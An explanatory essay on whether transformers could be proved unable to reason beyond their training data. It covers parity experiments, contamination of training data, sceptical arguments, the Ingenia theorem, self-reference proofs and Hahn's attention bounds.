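# Could transformers be proved unable to reason beyond their training data?

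## What it means for a transformer to have a limit

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of symbols and predicts the next one. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced the design in 2017, and it now underlies nearly all large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models learn from enormous collections of text. Researchers disagree about whether a model can solve problems unlike anything in its training data, or only problems that resemble ones already there. Some suspect that the design itself imposes a permanent barrier. To judge whether they are right, we need to know roughly how the network computes and which kind of failure the word "limit" refers to.

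### How a transformer computes

The network receives text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In every layer, an operation called attention combines information from different positions in the sequence. The network computes a "query", a "key" and a "value" for each position, all of them lists of numbers. The result at each position is a weighted average of the values at the positions it can draw on, and a value gets more weight the better its key matches the query. For a query *q* and keys *k*ⱼ, the weight on position *j* is exp(*q*·*k*ⱼ) divided by the sum of the same expression over all available positions. A small feed-forward network then transforms the result at each position, and the next layer repeats the process. In most language models, a position can draw only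 on itself and earlier positions.

An average doesn't depend on the order of its inputs, so the network needs a positional encoding to mark where each token is. One common kind rotates the queries and keys by an amount that depends on position, as Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers*, a survey of theoretical results. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can process at once.

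A transformer generates each token in a forward pass, which is one run through all its layers. The system adds that token to the text and runs the network again. Because the number of layers is fixed, a forward pass allows the same number of consecutive steps for a hard question as for an easy one, and Yuan and colleagues trace several theoretical bounds to this. Chain of thought loosens the constraint by having the model write out intermediate steps before it answers, so later forward passes can use what earlier ones wrote. "A transformer" can therefore mean a single forward pass or the whole process of generating text over many passes, and a limit on a single pass does not necessarily apply to the whole process.

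### Parity, and three ways to fail at it

Parity is the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an even number of ones. Suppose we train a transformer on strings of up to 30 bits and then test it on strings of 60. The rule is easy to state, but the answer depends on every bit. Changing any one bit changes the answer, so someone who knows only 59 of the 60 bits still has to guess.

A task lies beyond a transformer's representational limit if no setting of the network's weights can compute it. Theorists consider a single network of fixed size that has to be right at every input length, because for any one length a big enough network could store a table of every string and its answer. Parity is within the limit for at least some versions of the design. In 2022, David Chiang and Peter Cholak wrote down a two-layer transformer that computes it, and *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*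 (2026) takes their construction as one of its starting points. Other theorems show that some more restricted transformers cannot compute parity.

Training may not find good weights even when they exist. It starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them in whatever direction reduces the error on the examples. Zhu and Chiang (2026) point out in *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* that the existence of one set of weights that works is little evidence that a learner can reach it. A transformer faces a learnability limit when a solution exists but a given training method cannot find it with feasible data and computing.

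Parity looks much worse here. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, trained small four-layer transformers on strings of eight bits, of which only 256 exist. Given 65,536 training examples, five runs ended with between 49.7% and 59.1% of answers right on the training examples themselves, where guessing gets about half. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) had reported the same inability to fit the training set. But in *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024), models under three different positional encodings did learn parity at the lengths they trained on. The runs by Altabaa and colleagues were also short, at 2,048 updates each. A learnability limit always applies to a particular way of training, and changing the feedback can be enough to remove it. Altabaa and colleagues' small transformers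 failed to learn to tell whether a given connection appears in a list when they got feedback only on the final answer, but mostly learned it once they got feedback on every item in the list.

A model trained on parity may be right on every string of up to 30 bits and still be wrong at 60. The training data alone don't rule this out, because the rule "answer correctly up to 30 bits and say *even* after that" fits them as well as the real one. Which rule the model learns depends on its inductive bias, its built-in preference for some solutions over others that fit the same data. A model has a generalisation limit when it learns a task on its training distribution but gets it wrong elsewhere. The parity models in *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize* had such a limit, with accuracy dropping sharply to 50% beyond the trained lengths.

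Transformers can handle longer inputs when they write out their steps. A model can carry a running answer from bit to bit, so that 1, 0, 1, 1 gives *odd, odd, even, odd*, and each step depends only on the previous answer and the next bit. In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) built a chain of thought like this, in which the model uses only the original question and the latest step. They trained it on up to 30 bits, and it stayed accurate on inputs of up to 50 or 55 bits, depending on the random starting point. *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize* describes a model that combined written steps with a positional encoding that ties related tokens together, and was nearly perfect up to 100 bits.

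So even for the textbook hard case, the claim that "transformers cannot do parity" is too imprecise to accept or reject. Some transformers can represent parity, but short training runs often fail to find a solution that works in a single pass. Whether transformers can do parity on longer strings depends on the encoding and the format of the steps.

### Outside the training distribution

The 60-bit strings are out of distribution, meaning that they come from a different source of examples than the training data. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than 400 papers on language processing, defines this formally. The joint probability *p*(*x*, *y*) of an input *x* and its correct output *y* differs between training and test. In the parity example, only the inputs change, and the correct answer for any given string stays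 the same. The test would be unfair if the rule also changed without warning, because no learner could be expected to follow the new rule.

The most studied kind of shift is to inputs longer than any in training, and getting these right is called length generalisation. Several things can change as inputs get longer. *ALTA* (2024) trained transformers on parity up to length 20 and tested them on lengths 21 to 40. They got some of the longer strings right, but failed on strings with more *ones* than any training string. Abbe and colleagues kept the input size fixed and lengthened the reasoning instead. Their model learned to trace 6-step paths through networks of 24 points, but it failed on 12-step paths through networks of the same size until they gave it the step-by-step format that had helped with parity.

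A second form of novelty is a new combination of known parts. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) illustrates this with a model trained on operations applied to the letters A P P L. The test string P A L P has the same letters in a new order, so it tests compositional generalisation, while A P P Y includes a letter absent from the training inputs, so it tests the model on new symbols. The distinction also applies outside this toy example. Someone who understands multiplication and seven-digit numbers has the parts for a problem they have never seen, whereas someone who meets a new symbol has only its context to go on.

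New domains are the most loosely defined category, and Hupkes and colleagues concede that nobody has a precise definition of a domain. For example, a system trained to judge the tone of reviews for one sort of product may have to judge reviews of another, or a translation system trained on edited prose may encounter internet slang.

All of this assumes that someone knows what was in the training data. Experimenters know this for the small models they train in the laboratory, but outsiders don't know it for large commercial ones. Altabaa and colleagues found that none of five pretrained language models could reliably compute parity at 128 bits when they had to answer without reasoning first, and that GPT-5 could once it was allowed to reason. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether that was length generalisation, because they don't know how long the parity problems in GPT-5's training data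 were, if there were any. A particular random string of 128 bits is almost certainly new to the model, but the method for checking parity is in many textbooks.

The difficulty grows as models train on more data, which now includes a considerable share of the internet. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) observes that this blurs the line between what is inside the training distribution and what is outside it. Removing exact copies of test questions does not solve this. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for "semantic duplicates", which are examples that share the logical core of a test question but are worded differently. They found at least one for every question in MBPP, a set of basic programming exercises, and for 76% of the harder CodeForces competition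 problems, even though they searched only 1% of the main training text, along with all of the later, more specialised training data. No standard filter caught more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

Some of the gains from such duplicates extend to questions that were not duplicated. When the team trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning about stories, its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves. Its accuracy on a related test barely changed, though this comparison is weak because Olmo 3 was close to guessing on that test to begin with. The model had learned something specific to MuSR, even though the other half of the questions was literally unseen.

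The opposite risk is that any success gets attributed to something similar in an undisclosed corpus, which would make the claim that transformers fail beyond their training data impossible to refute. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training example as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question. That rule is sensible for auditing a benchmark, but as a definition of "already seen" it would favour the sceptic far too much, since learning one problem well enough to solve another is what people ordinarily mean by generalising. One way to avoid this problem is to build a small setting where researchers control what is new to the model, as in *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), which starts from a collection of simple stories with no spelling mistakes and then tests models on stories with typos. However, a result about typos in children's stories may not transfer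 to anything larger.

### What counts as reasoning

Reasoning here means reaching correct answers to unfamiliar problems by valid steps. This definition closely follows *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a 2024 essay on the AI safety forums, which requires careful step-by-step thinking and the ability to apply it in novel situations. It excludes memorised answers to familiar problems and lucky guesses, but it allows chain of thought and does not require perfection. The essay notes that people are not fully general reasoners either, since almost nobody can play seven-dimensional noughts and crosses in their head, even though the game is simple to define.

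Some writers require more than the working definition does. In one tradition that Hupkes and colleagues describe, a model has to have learned the task in the way its designers intended, and a failure under changed conditions counts as proof that it did not. Nouha Dziri of the Allen Institute for AI argues similarly in Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* that a system that truly reasons about multiplication should have acquired the underlying algorithm. Her team trained GPT-3 on 1.8 million multiplications, including three-digit by three-digit and two-digit by four-digit problems. On four-digit by three-digit problems, it was right 2% of the time. That is also a failure by the working definition, so the two standards often give the same result. They differ when a model solves unfamiliar problems with steps that check out, but a critic still doubts that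 the written steps produced the answer.

### A proof and a decade

A demanding standard for showing that transformers cannot reason in this sense beyond their training data would require both a proof of a limit on what they can represent or how they generalise, and about ten years of failed attempts to get round that limit. Both are needed because a theorem may apply only to a simplified network that nobody uses, and a run of failures may only mean that nobody has yet found the right encoding or training method. The transformer is only nine years old, so no theorem about it has yet had its full decade. The remaining questions are whether any known result comes close to this standard, and whether meeting it would settle the matter.

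People who expect a fundamental limit have different limits in mind. Yuan and colleagues point to structural barriers: the fixed number of layers, the difficulty of representing sharp rules with smooth functions, and the limited information that can pass between positions. They accept that longer written reasoning removes some of these barriers. Binghui Peng, who has helped prove bounds on transformers, told Quanta Magazine that larger models can solve harder problems, but that the problems can always grow too. François Chollet, who created the ARC visual puzzles, argued in 2024 that language models only match new problems to the vast number they have already seen. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has raised related objections since the 1990s.

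Landgrebe and Smith (2026) make the most sweeping claim in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, where they argue that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible. They grant that representational capacity is not the bottleneck. They argue that learning from data works only if the future resembles the sample, and that human behaviour cannot be sampled adequately because it is produced by a complex system that never settles into stable averages. If they are right, their argument counts against every system that learns statistically from data, not only transformers.

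Among those who doubt that transformers have such a limit, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that scaling up existing methods would plausibly produce systems able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027. Andrew Wilson of New York University gave a narrower reason, suggesting to Quanta Magazine that basic fixes might help a lot without a new architecture. He cited work by Tom Goldstein's group at the University of Maryland, which added positional information to each digit and trained a transformer on 20-digit addition. The model got 98% accuracy on 100-digit numbers, against about 3% without the change. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* was initially undecided. Within months, after OpenAI's o1-preview did much better on planning puzzles that had defeated earlier models, it was updated with a note that readers should now lean significantly towards language models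 being capable of general reasoning.

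## What a proof would have to show

Nobody could prove the sentence "transformers cannot reason" as it stands, because it leaves out most of what a theorem has to specify. It doesn't specify which transformers it covers, how their makers trained them and on what, which problems they get wrong and how often, or how large a problem has to be before the failures begin. With the gaps marked, the claim looks something like this:

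> If a transformer in class *M* is trained by method *P* on examples from source *D*, then at every problem size *n* above *n*₀ it gives wrong answers to at least a fraction *ε* of the problems of task *T* that come from a different source, *Q*.

Some ways of filling the blanks give theorems that are true but uninteresting. Suppose *T* is the halting problem, the task of telling whether any given program will ever stop running. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can get this right in every case, so no transformer can either. But people can't do it, and nobody took "reasoning" to mean that. A useful proof would need to fill the blanks in a way that sceptics and their critics both recognise as what they were arguing about.

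### What belongs in the blanks

The class *M* has to include the models people use, run the way people use them. These models write a chain of thought before they answer, so a theorem about a single forward pass doesn't cover them. The best-known theorems of that kind place a single pass inside TC0, a class of problems that shallow circuits can solve. Applying them to a system like GPT-5, which could do 128-bit parity when it reasoned first, requires a further argument. Many deployed systems can also write and run programs. A sceptic may want to exclude this, arguing that the program then solves the problem, but the theorem has to state the exclusion.

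People must be able to do the task *T*. Complexity theorists study a large family of puzzles called NP-complete problems, for which nobody knows a fast general method. A reader commenting on *Complexity no bar to AI* remarked that if solving them quickly is the hallmark of intelligence, then "humans are as dumb as rocks". One way to check a proposed proof is to replace the word "transformer" with "person" and see whether the argument still holds. If it does, the theorem may be correct, but it can't show that transformers lack something people have, and it doesn't rule out transformers doing any reasoning that people have done.

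A proof would have to show that transformers fail at problem sizes people care about. Theorems about computation usually describe what happens as *n* grows without end, and they can be misleading about any particular *n*. By convention, an algorithm that takes *n*¹⁰ steps is tractable, because the number of steps is a fixed power of *n*, while one that takes 2^(*n*/100) steps is intractable. Yet at *n* = 1,000 the tractable algorithm needs 10³⁰ steps and the intractable one needs about a thousand. So a proof that transformers fail "for large enough *n*" also needs to give an explicit size *n*₀ beyond which they fail.

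The failure also has to occur often. Many impossibility proofs use a diagonal argument, which uses the system's own description to construct an input that the system must answer wrongly. This proves that an error exists, but *ε* could still be arbitrarily close to zero. Theorists have used such arguments to prove that language models must sometimes hallucinate, or state falsehoods. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) urges care in drawing practical conclusions from these proofs, because the probability of hallucination can be made very small. For the claim about reasoning, *Q* should produce problems that someone might plausibly meet, and the model should get a good share of them wrong.

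A theorem about generalisation also has to use some fact about transformers. It would have to show that the solutions they tend to find in training are wrong. Showing that some conceivable learner would fit the short parity strings and fail on longer ones isn't enough, because transformers may have a different inductive bias. The no-free-lunch theorems aren't enough either, because they compare learners across all conceivable problems and don't show how a particular learner does on the problems found in our world.

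If a proof relies on an unproved conjecture, the theorem should state it. The usual one is P ≠ NP, which means roughly that some problems have answers that are easy to check but hard to find. Nearly all specialists believe it, but nobody has proved it. Relying on a conjecture is acceptable, and the security of online banking relies on stronger ones. But the result is then conditional, and a reader who doubts the conjecture may doubt the conclusion.

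Lastly, the limit should hold under small changes of format. A theorem that covered only transformers without the positional information that Goldstein's group added for long sums could have been true, but it would have stopped mattering once someone added that information. The proof should therefore cover a reasonable family of encodings, written steps and training methods. Nobody can list every small change in advance, which is the main reason to want a decade of attempts as well as a proof.

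### Five kinds of sceptical argument

Few sceptics have put their case in this form. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) translates well-known arguments into the language of the theory of computation to see what each would need to establish. The disputed ability, in his account, is "human-level language generation", which he admits is hard to define. Under one candidate definition, a system has this ability if nobody, not even an expert testing its knowledge and reasoning, can tell its language from a person's in any setting. He then sorts the arguments into five types.

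| Type | What the sceptic claims | An argument that Guerzhoy puts here |
|---|---|---|
| Uncomputable | No computer program of any kind could do it | The physicist Roger Penrose's argument from Gödel's incompleteness theorems |
| Intractable | A program could do it, but not in any feasible time | The philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument that thinking requires solving the "frame problem", which is intractable in general |
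| Unlearnable | A model could do it efficiently, but could not learn to from a feasible amount of data | The AI researcher Yann LeCun's argument that language models lack a model of the world |
| Insufficient capacity | The model cannot represent what the ability requires | The comparison of language models to "stochastic parrots" that stitch together likely phrases |
| Category error | The ability is not a computational process in the first place | The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's argument that text alone cannot teach meaning |

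Insufficient capacity corresponds to a representational limit, and unlearnability to a learnability limit. A generalisation limit has no separate row. A model that solves its training problems but fails on others would presumably count as unable to learn the ability from feasible data, so the unlearnability row covers two rather different limits.

For claims of uncomputability and intractability, Guerzhoy separates people who assert the limit from people who suspect it, because only an assertion needs a proof. Even the arguments he can state precisely are far from provable, usually because cognitive scientists cannot yet describe the human ability well enough or because the available theorems cover the worst case but not the average case.

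Guerzhoy finds that many of the arguments come down to learnability, including some that sound much stronger. LeCun has argued that human-level language needs an internal model of how the world works. Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern mathematics of causation, has argued that intelligence needs reasoning about interventions. Neither gives a reason why a neural network could not represent these things. On Guerzhoy's reading, they doubt that it would learn them from its data.

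Guerzhoy's finding depends partly on how he classifies sceptics' claims. When someone says that language models lack a mechanism, he treats this by default as a claim about learnability, because universal approximation theorems suggest that neural networks can represent a very wide range of mechanisms. But in those theorems, the network can be as large as the function requires. A sceptic who believes that a network of fixed depth cannot implement the mechanism for all input lengths is making a claim about capacity, and could reasonably object to Guerzhoy's classification.

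Still, many of the famous arguments have little bearing on capacity, and a learnability claim is more exposed to new evidence because it holds for a given training method and amount of data, both of which keep changing. In 2020, Bender and Koller predicted that GPT-2 could not complete "Three plus five equals", and argued that no pure language model could. Guerzhoy notes that GPT-3's success counted against the prediction, and that either more scale or something like a world model learned from text could explain the success.

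### The Ingenia theorem

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, is the boldest published attempt to prove a limit on what can be learned. They conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even one coherent capacity of a mind, such as reasoning. Their result covers every kind of machine learning, including transformers.

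They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation *s* with a behaviour *b* that a person might show in it, and both are strings of bits. The examples come from a distribution 𝒟. Situations have length *n*, the engineer's program may not be longer than *K*, and for each situation a set *B*ₛ of the possible behaviours *B* counts as human-like. The task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program *A* such that

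Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*).

The fraction |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| is the chance that a randomly chosen behaviour is acceptable. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, guessing succeeds 1% of the time, and Dr Ingenia's program has to beat 1% by some margin ε(*n*). The margin can shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than one over some fixed power of *n*. She doesn't need to succeed every time, as long as her chance of success stays above a similar threshold.

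They also make her job easier in other ways. Her data contain no errors and no sampling bias, and she can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented. They also grant that human cognition is a form of computation, so a suitable program exists. They reason that if the problem is intractable even under these assumptions, the real problem must be at least as hard.

The proof works by reduction, showing that a fast solution to one problem would give a fast solution to another that is already known to be hard. The hard problem here is Perfect-vs-Chance. You receive examples that each pair a string of *n* bits with a single bit, and you must decide which of two things is true, given a guarantee that one of them is. Either some efficient program of at most a given size predicts the extra bit perfectly, or no program of that size predicts it noticeably better than a coin toss. Encryption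 illustrates why this is difficult, since a short program can produce output that looks like noise to anyone without the key. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this kind of problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in the class NP.

Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. We could give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance as if they were situations and behaviours, then test the program it produced on fresh examples. The method may fail on any one attempt, so we would run it many times and keep the best program. If a perfect predictor exists, one of the runs should produce a program that beats chance. If none exists, no program that the method is allowed to output can beat chance. The test would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is supposed to be impossible, so the fast learning method cannot exist. Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia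 theorem. It assumes that NP-hard problems have no fast solutions, which depends on conjectures such as P ≠ NP, or a version of it that allows for randomised algorithms.

### Human behaviour and arbitrary data

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, points out that in the proof 𝒟 starts as the distribution of human behaviour but ends as any distribution at all. Dr Ingenia needed a method that works on data from people, but the proof applies that method to new examples from Perfect-vs-Chance and assumes it still works. A method could learn human behaviour very well and still fail on bits chosen to look like noise, in which case the reduction would not work.

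The proof would be valid if we redefined AI-by-Learning as the task of learning from *any* source of examples, but it would then show only that no fast method learns everything, which computer scientists have accepted since the 1980s. Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. For example, people's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and the scenes they look at have the layered structure of natural images.

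Guerzhoy adds a reductio ad absurdum. Nothing in the mathematics refers to people, so we can replace "human-like AI" with "recognising the pictures in ImageNet", a well-known collection of labelled photographs. The same proof would then show that learning to classify those pictures is intractable, although neural networks have done it well since 2012. A defender could answer that the photographs have a fixed size, while van Rooij and colleagues are concerned with human abilities that must cope with an unlimited variety of situations. That difference is real, but it still doesn't connect people's behaviour to the hard examples in the proof.

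Another difficulty is that the theorem sets such a low bar. If every possible string of 200 characters counts as a behaviour, almost none of them is something a person would write. Chance level is therefore practically zero, and a chatbot that gives a human-like reply to one question in ten easily exceeds it. If the theorem applied to human conversation at that length, existing chatbots would already refute it. Van Rooij and colleagues maintain that current systems do not meet the standard, and that however much they improve they will be wrong in exponentially many situations. But there are 2ⁿ situations of length *n*, and 1% of 2ⁿ is also exponentially large, so a system could be wrong that often and still be right 99% of the time. The theorem might still apply to much longer situations, but it gives no *n*₀ at which it would start to.

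In the original paper, van Rooij and colleagues note that a person with pen and paper can in principle carry out any computation. One could argue from this that human behaviour includes nearly arbitrary functions after all. Guerzhoy raises two objections to this argument. First, it isn't obvious that people carry out arbitrary algorithms, rather than known ones and close variations on them. Second, if people use paper, what they write down could be part of the data, which may make learning much easier, as written steps did for parity. Leaving their writing out of the data can make the task hopeless simply because necessary information is missing. For example, if someone encrypts a message with a secret random key and the key is removed from the data, other people can't predict the encrypted message either.

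In a later article, *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest restate the result more strongly, writing that the sun will die out before machine learning produces a human-level system. Its main text does not address Guerzhoy's objection. A repaired proof would need a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. It would also have to account for inductive bias, since a learner with the right built-in preferences might succeed where a blind search would take too long.

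Children, like transformers, learn how to behave from examples of situations and behaviour. If 𝒟 could be anything, the theorem would apply to children too, and no child could be sure of doing better than chance. Children succeed because human behaviour has structure and they come equipped to learn it. If we accept this explanation for children, we need a separate argument that no machine could be similarly equipped.

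In his taxonomy, Guerzhoy extends this argument to evolution. If the physical world produced creatures with human-level language, and producing such creatures is intractable provided that P ≠ NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. He thinks it would be more reasonable to doubt that P ≠ NP. I think he leaves out a possibility. Evolution had no human behaviour to copy and found brains of one particular size by trial and error, so learning from behaviour could be intractable in general while another method is feasible. That doesn't help the sceptic much, because engineers can use other methods too. Developers already train reasoning models partly by rewarding correct answers, which gives a model information that a sample of human behaviour does not contain.

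### Counting operations

In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) argue from the amount of computation a language model does when it answers that, beyond a certain complexity, models can neither carry out a task nor check whether a result is right. They apply this to agents, which are systems that use a language model to act with some independence.

An argument of this kind relies on counting operations. Attention compares each token with the ones before it, so the work in a pass over *N* tokens grows roughly as *N*². If a task requires work that grows as *N*³, a single pass can't finish it once the input is long enough.

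That length may be large. Suppose a task requires examining every group of three among 1,000 items, each one token long. There are about 166 million such groups. A single attention operation over 1,000 tokens makes about half a million comparisons, but a large model contains thousands of these operations, so a pass makes billions of comparisons. A transformer may be unable to use them to examine every group, but the number of comparisons alone doesn't rule it out.

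Chain of thought weakens the argument further, because the model runs another pass for every token it writes. Over a chain of *N*^1.5 tokens, or about 32,000 tokens for 1,000 items, even one attention operation makes on the order of *N*³ comparisons. A longer chain or a bigger model raises the limit further. Some tasks would still need more computation than any realistic model and chain could provide, but they would also be too much for a person to work through by hand. Someone who examined one group of three per second, without sleeping, would need more than five years to get through all 166 million groups in a set of 1,000 items. In practice, that person would write a short program, and an agent with access to a computer can do the same.

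### A program that refers to its judge

In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove, without relying on any unproved conjecture, that no accurate and trusted system reasons at human level. They call a system accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, although it may answer "don't know". It is trusted if people assume it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving each problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

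The proof adapts the methods of Gödel and Turing. Let *A* be a system that examines computer programs and judges whether they stop on every input. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program *G* that takes as input another program *P* and a record of *A* at work. *G* checks whether the record really shows *A* examining *P* and concluding that *P* always stops. If it doesn't, *G* stops immediately. If it does, *G* runs *P* on the same input and then gives a different output from *P*'s.

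*G* always stops if *A* is accurate, because *G* runs *P* only when *A* has correctly determined that *P* will stop. Anyone who trusts *A* can therefore prove in a few lines that *G* always stops. But *A* itself has to answer "don't know". If *A* answered that *G* always stops, we could give *G* its own code together with the record of that result, and *G* would have to give a different output from the one it gives.

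Training a new version of *A* to recognise *G* doesn't help, since the new version has its own *G*. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning and to finding routes through networks. They also prove a similar result for systems that give probabilities, which need only be within 0.25 of the truth.

*A* could be any system that someone can write as a program, not just a transformer, and if human thought is a kind of computation, *A* could be a person. If a mathematician never made mistakes, a colleague who trusted her completely could prove that the mathematician's version of *G* always stops, but the mathematician herself could never say so. The theorem doesn't apply to actual mathematicians or language models because both make mistakes.

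Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that people reason better than machines in general. They distinguish their theorem from the older argument by Penrose and the philosopher John Lucas that people can see truths no machine can reach. A standard objection to that argument is that people can't be certain their own reasoning is sound. In the new theorem, the human advantage comes entirely from the assumption that *A* is accurate. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that theirs is a worst-case result and that a system subject to it could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They suggest that questions that require a system to reason about itself may become less far-fetched as systems become more general, but a model that failed only on its own version of *G* would still be an extraordinarily good reasoner.

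### Errors that accumulate

Another argument associated with LeCun is that an early mistake in a long answer can spoil everything that follows. If each step has a probability *e* of going wrong and the model never recovers from an error, the probability of completing *n* steps correctly is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, a model would complete 500 steps correctly only 0.7% of the time.

The arithmetic is right, but it applies equally to people. A mathematician who makes an error once in a hundred steps and never checks earlier steps would also complete a 500-step proof correctly only 0.7% of the time. People manage long proofs because they reread their work and other people check it.

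A model with a chain of thought can also reread its work. If it catches 95% of its errors and redoes those steps, the rate of uncaught errors falls from 1% to about 0.05% per step, and the chance of completing 500 steps correctly rises to about 78%. It redoes only about five steps on average, though the checks also take computation.

| Steps | No checking | One check that catches 95% of errors | Three independent checks of the same quality |
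|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.7% | 78% | 99.9% |
| 5,000 | practically 0% | 8% | 99.4% |

One check of fixed quality only postpones the decline, as the figures for 5,000 steps show. More checks can delay it much longer if they are independent. Independence is the weakest assumption in the more hopeful calculation, because a model that has misunderstood a step may misunderstand it again when it checks. Three checks that tend to miss the same errors catch few more than one check would. Different models, or software that verifies each line of a formal proof, are less likely to miss the same errors.

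To turn the argument into a theorem about transformers, someone would have to prove a lower bound on how often a transformer makes an error that its own checks also miss. The bound would have to hold on ordinary problems, and it would have to hold despite every practical way of making the checks more independent. It can't be derived from the formula (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which contains nothing specific to transformers.

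## Proofs about what a transformer can compute

In 2019, three years before Chiang and Cholak wrote down their parity network, Michael Hahn gave the first proofs that transformers cannot represent certain tasks, including parity. In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, he studied a single forward pass and began with a simplified network that uses hard attention. Each attention operation, or head, in such a network takes all its information from the one position whose key best matches the query.

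A few input bits can control where a hard-attention head attends. For example, if a head always picks the earliest 1 in the string, setting the first bit to 1 makes the head pick that bit, whatever the others are. Hahn proved a similar result for every hard-attention transformer, however many layers it has. Suppose we leave, say, 90% of the bits free. For long enough strings, we can then set the other 10% so that the final answer depends on at most *c* of the free bits, where *c* does not grow with the string's length. The proof goes layer by layer. Once a few fixed bits control where the first layer attends, each of that layer's outputs depends on only a few bits, and the same argument applies to the second layer.

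If *c* is 50, a string of 1,000 bits has 900 free bits, and at least 850 of them have no effect on the network's output. Flipping one of those bits changes the parity but not the output. The network is therefore right on exactly half of the strings that contain the fixed bits, which is no better than guessing.

The theorem assumes almost nothing about the rest of the network, so the feed-forward parts could compute any function. But hard attention is a severe restriction, because a head that attends to only one position can't take an average. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) point out in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that hard-attention transformers can't decide whether a string has more ones than zeros. A single ordinary attention layer can, by averaging the bits and comparing the result with one half.

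Hahn's weaker result for ordinary, or soft, attention is that changing one input symbol moves the final output by at most a constant divided by the input length *n*. The network's weights keep the attention scores within a fixed range, so no position can receive more than a fixed multiple of 1/*n* of the attention. If a head spreads its attention evenly over 1,000 bits, flipping one bit moves the average by 0.001, and later layers can magnify that only by a fixed factor. Flipping one bit also changes whether the number of ones is even or odd, but when the string is long, the network must give almost the same probabilities before and after the flip.

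That limits the network's confidence, but it may still be right every time. If it gives "odd" a probability of 50.1% for every odd string and 49.9% for every even one, the likelier answer is always correct. Hahn explained that he could not rule this out for his harder tasks because a proof that soft attention fails at evaluating logical formulas would have settled a famous open problem in the theory of computation.

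### A network that computes parity

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, showed that soft attention allows perfect accuracy on parity. Their two-layer network finds the number of ones, *k*, and then checks whether position *k* in the string is odd or even. In the string 1, 0, 1, 1, for example, *k* is 3 and position 3 is odd, so the number of ones is odd.

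The first attention layer spreads its attention evenly, which gives the fraction *k*/*n*, where *n* counts the bits plus a marker at the start. The positional encoding supplies the fraction *i*/*n* at each position *i*. The feed-forward network compares the two fractions and marks only the position where *i* equals *k*, which is position 3 in the example. The encoding also supplies +1 at even positions and −1 at odd ones. In the second layer, one head gives more attention to odd positions and another gives more to even positions. The network then subtracts the second head's output from the first's, and the sign of the difference shows whether the marked position is odd. Since 3 is odd, the answer in the example is "odd".

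When *n* is even, the final number is (−1)^(*k*+1) · 2 tanh(*c*)/*n*², where *c* is any positive constant, so it is positive exactly when *k* is odd. Chiang and Cholak built the network, and it classified every string they tried correctly, at lengths up to 1,000. But with *c* = 1 and *n* = 1,000, an odd string gets a final number of about 0.0000015, and the network gives "odd" a probability of about 0.5000004, a narrow margin that Hahn's theorem predicts.

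Layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales each list of numbers to a fixed spread, can keep confidence from fading by stretching the tiny difference to full size, however long the string is. In practice, engineers add a small constant to that step to avoid dividing by zero, and this makes confidence fade again on long strings.

The encoding *i*/*n* depends on the length of the whole string, which isn't available to a language model processing text from left to right. Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2025), in *A completely uniform transformer for parity*, removed that dependence by using a third layer. Their network still needed every position to see the entire string, and they put no limit on how fast the numbers in its positional encoding grow. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* gives a four-layer network without either limitation, using soft attention and no layer normalisation.

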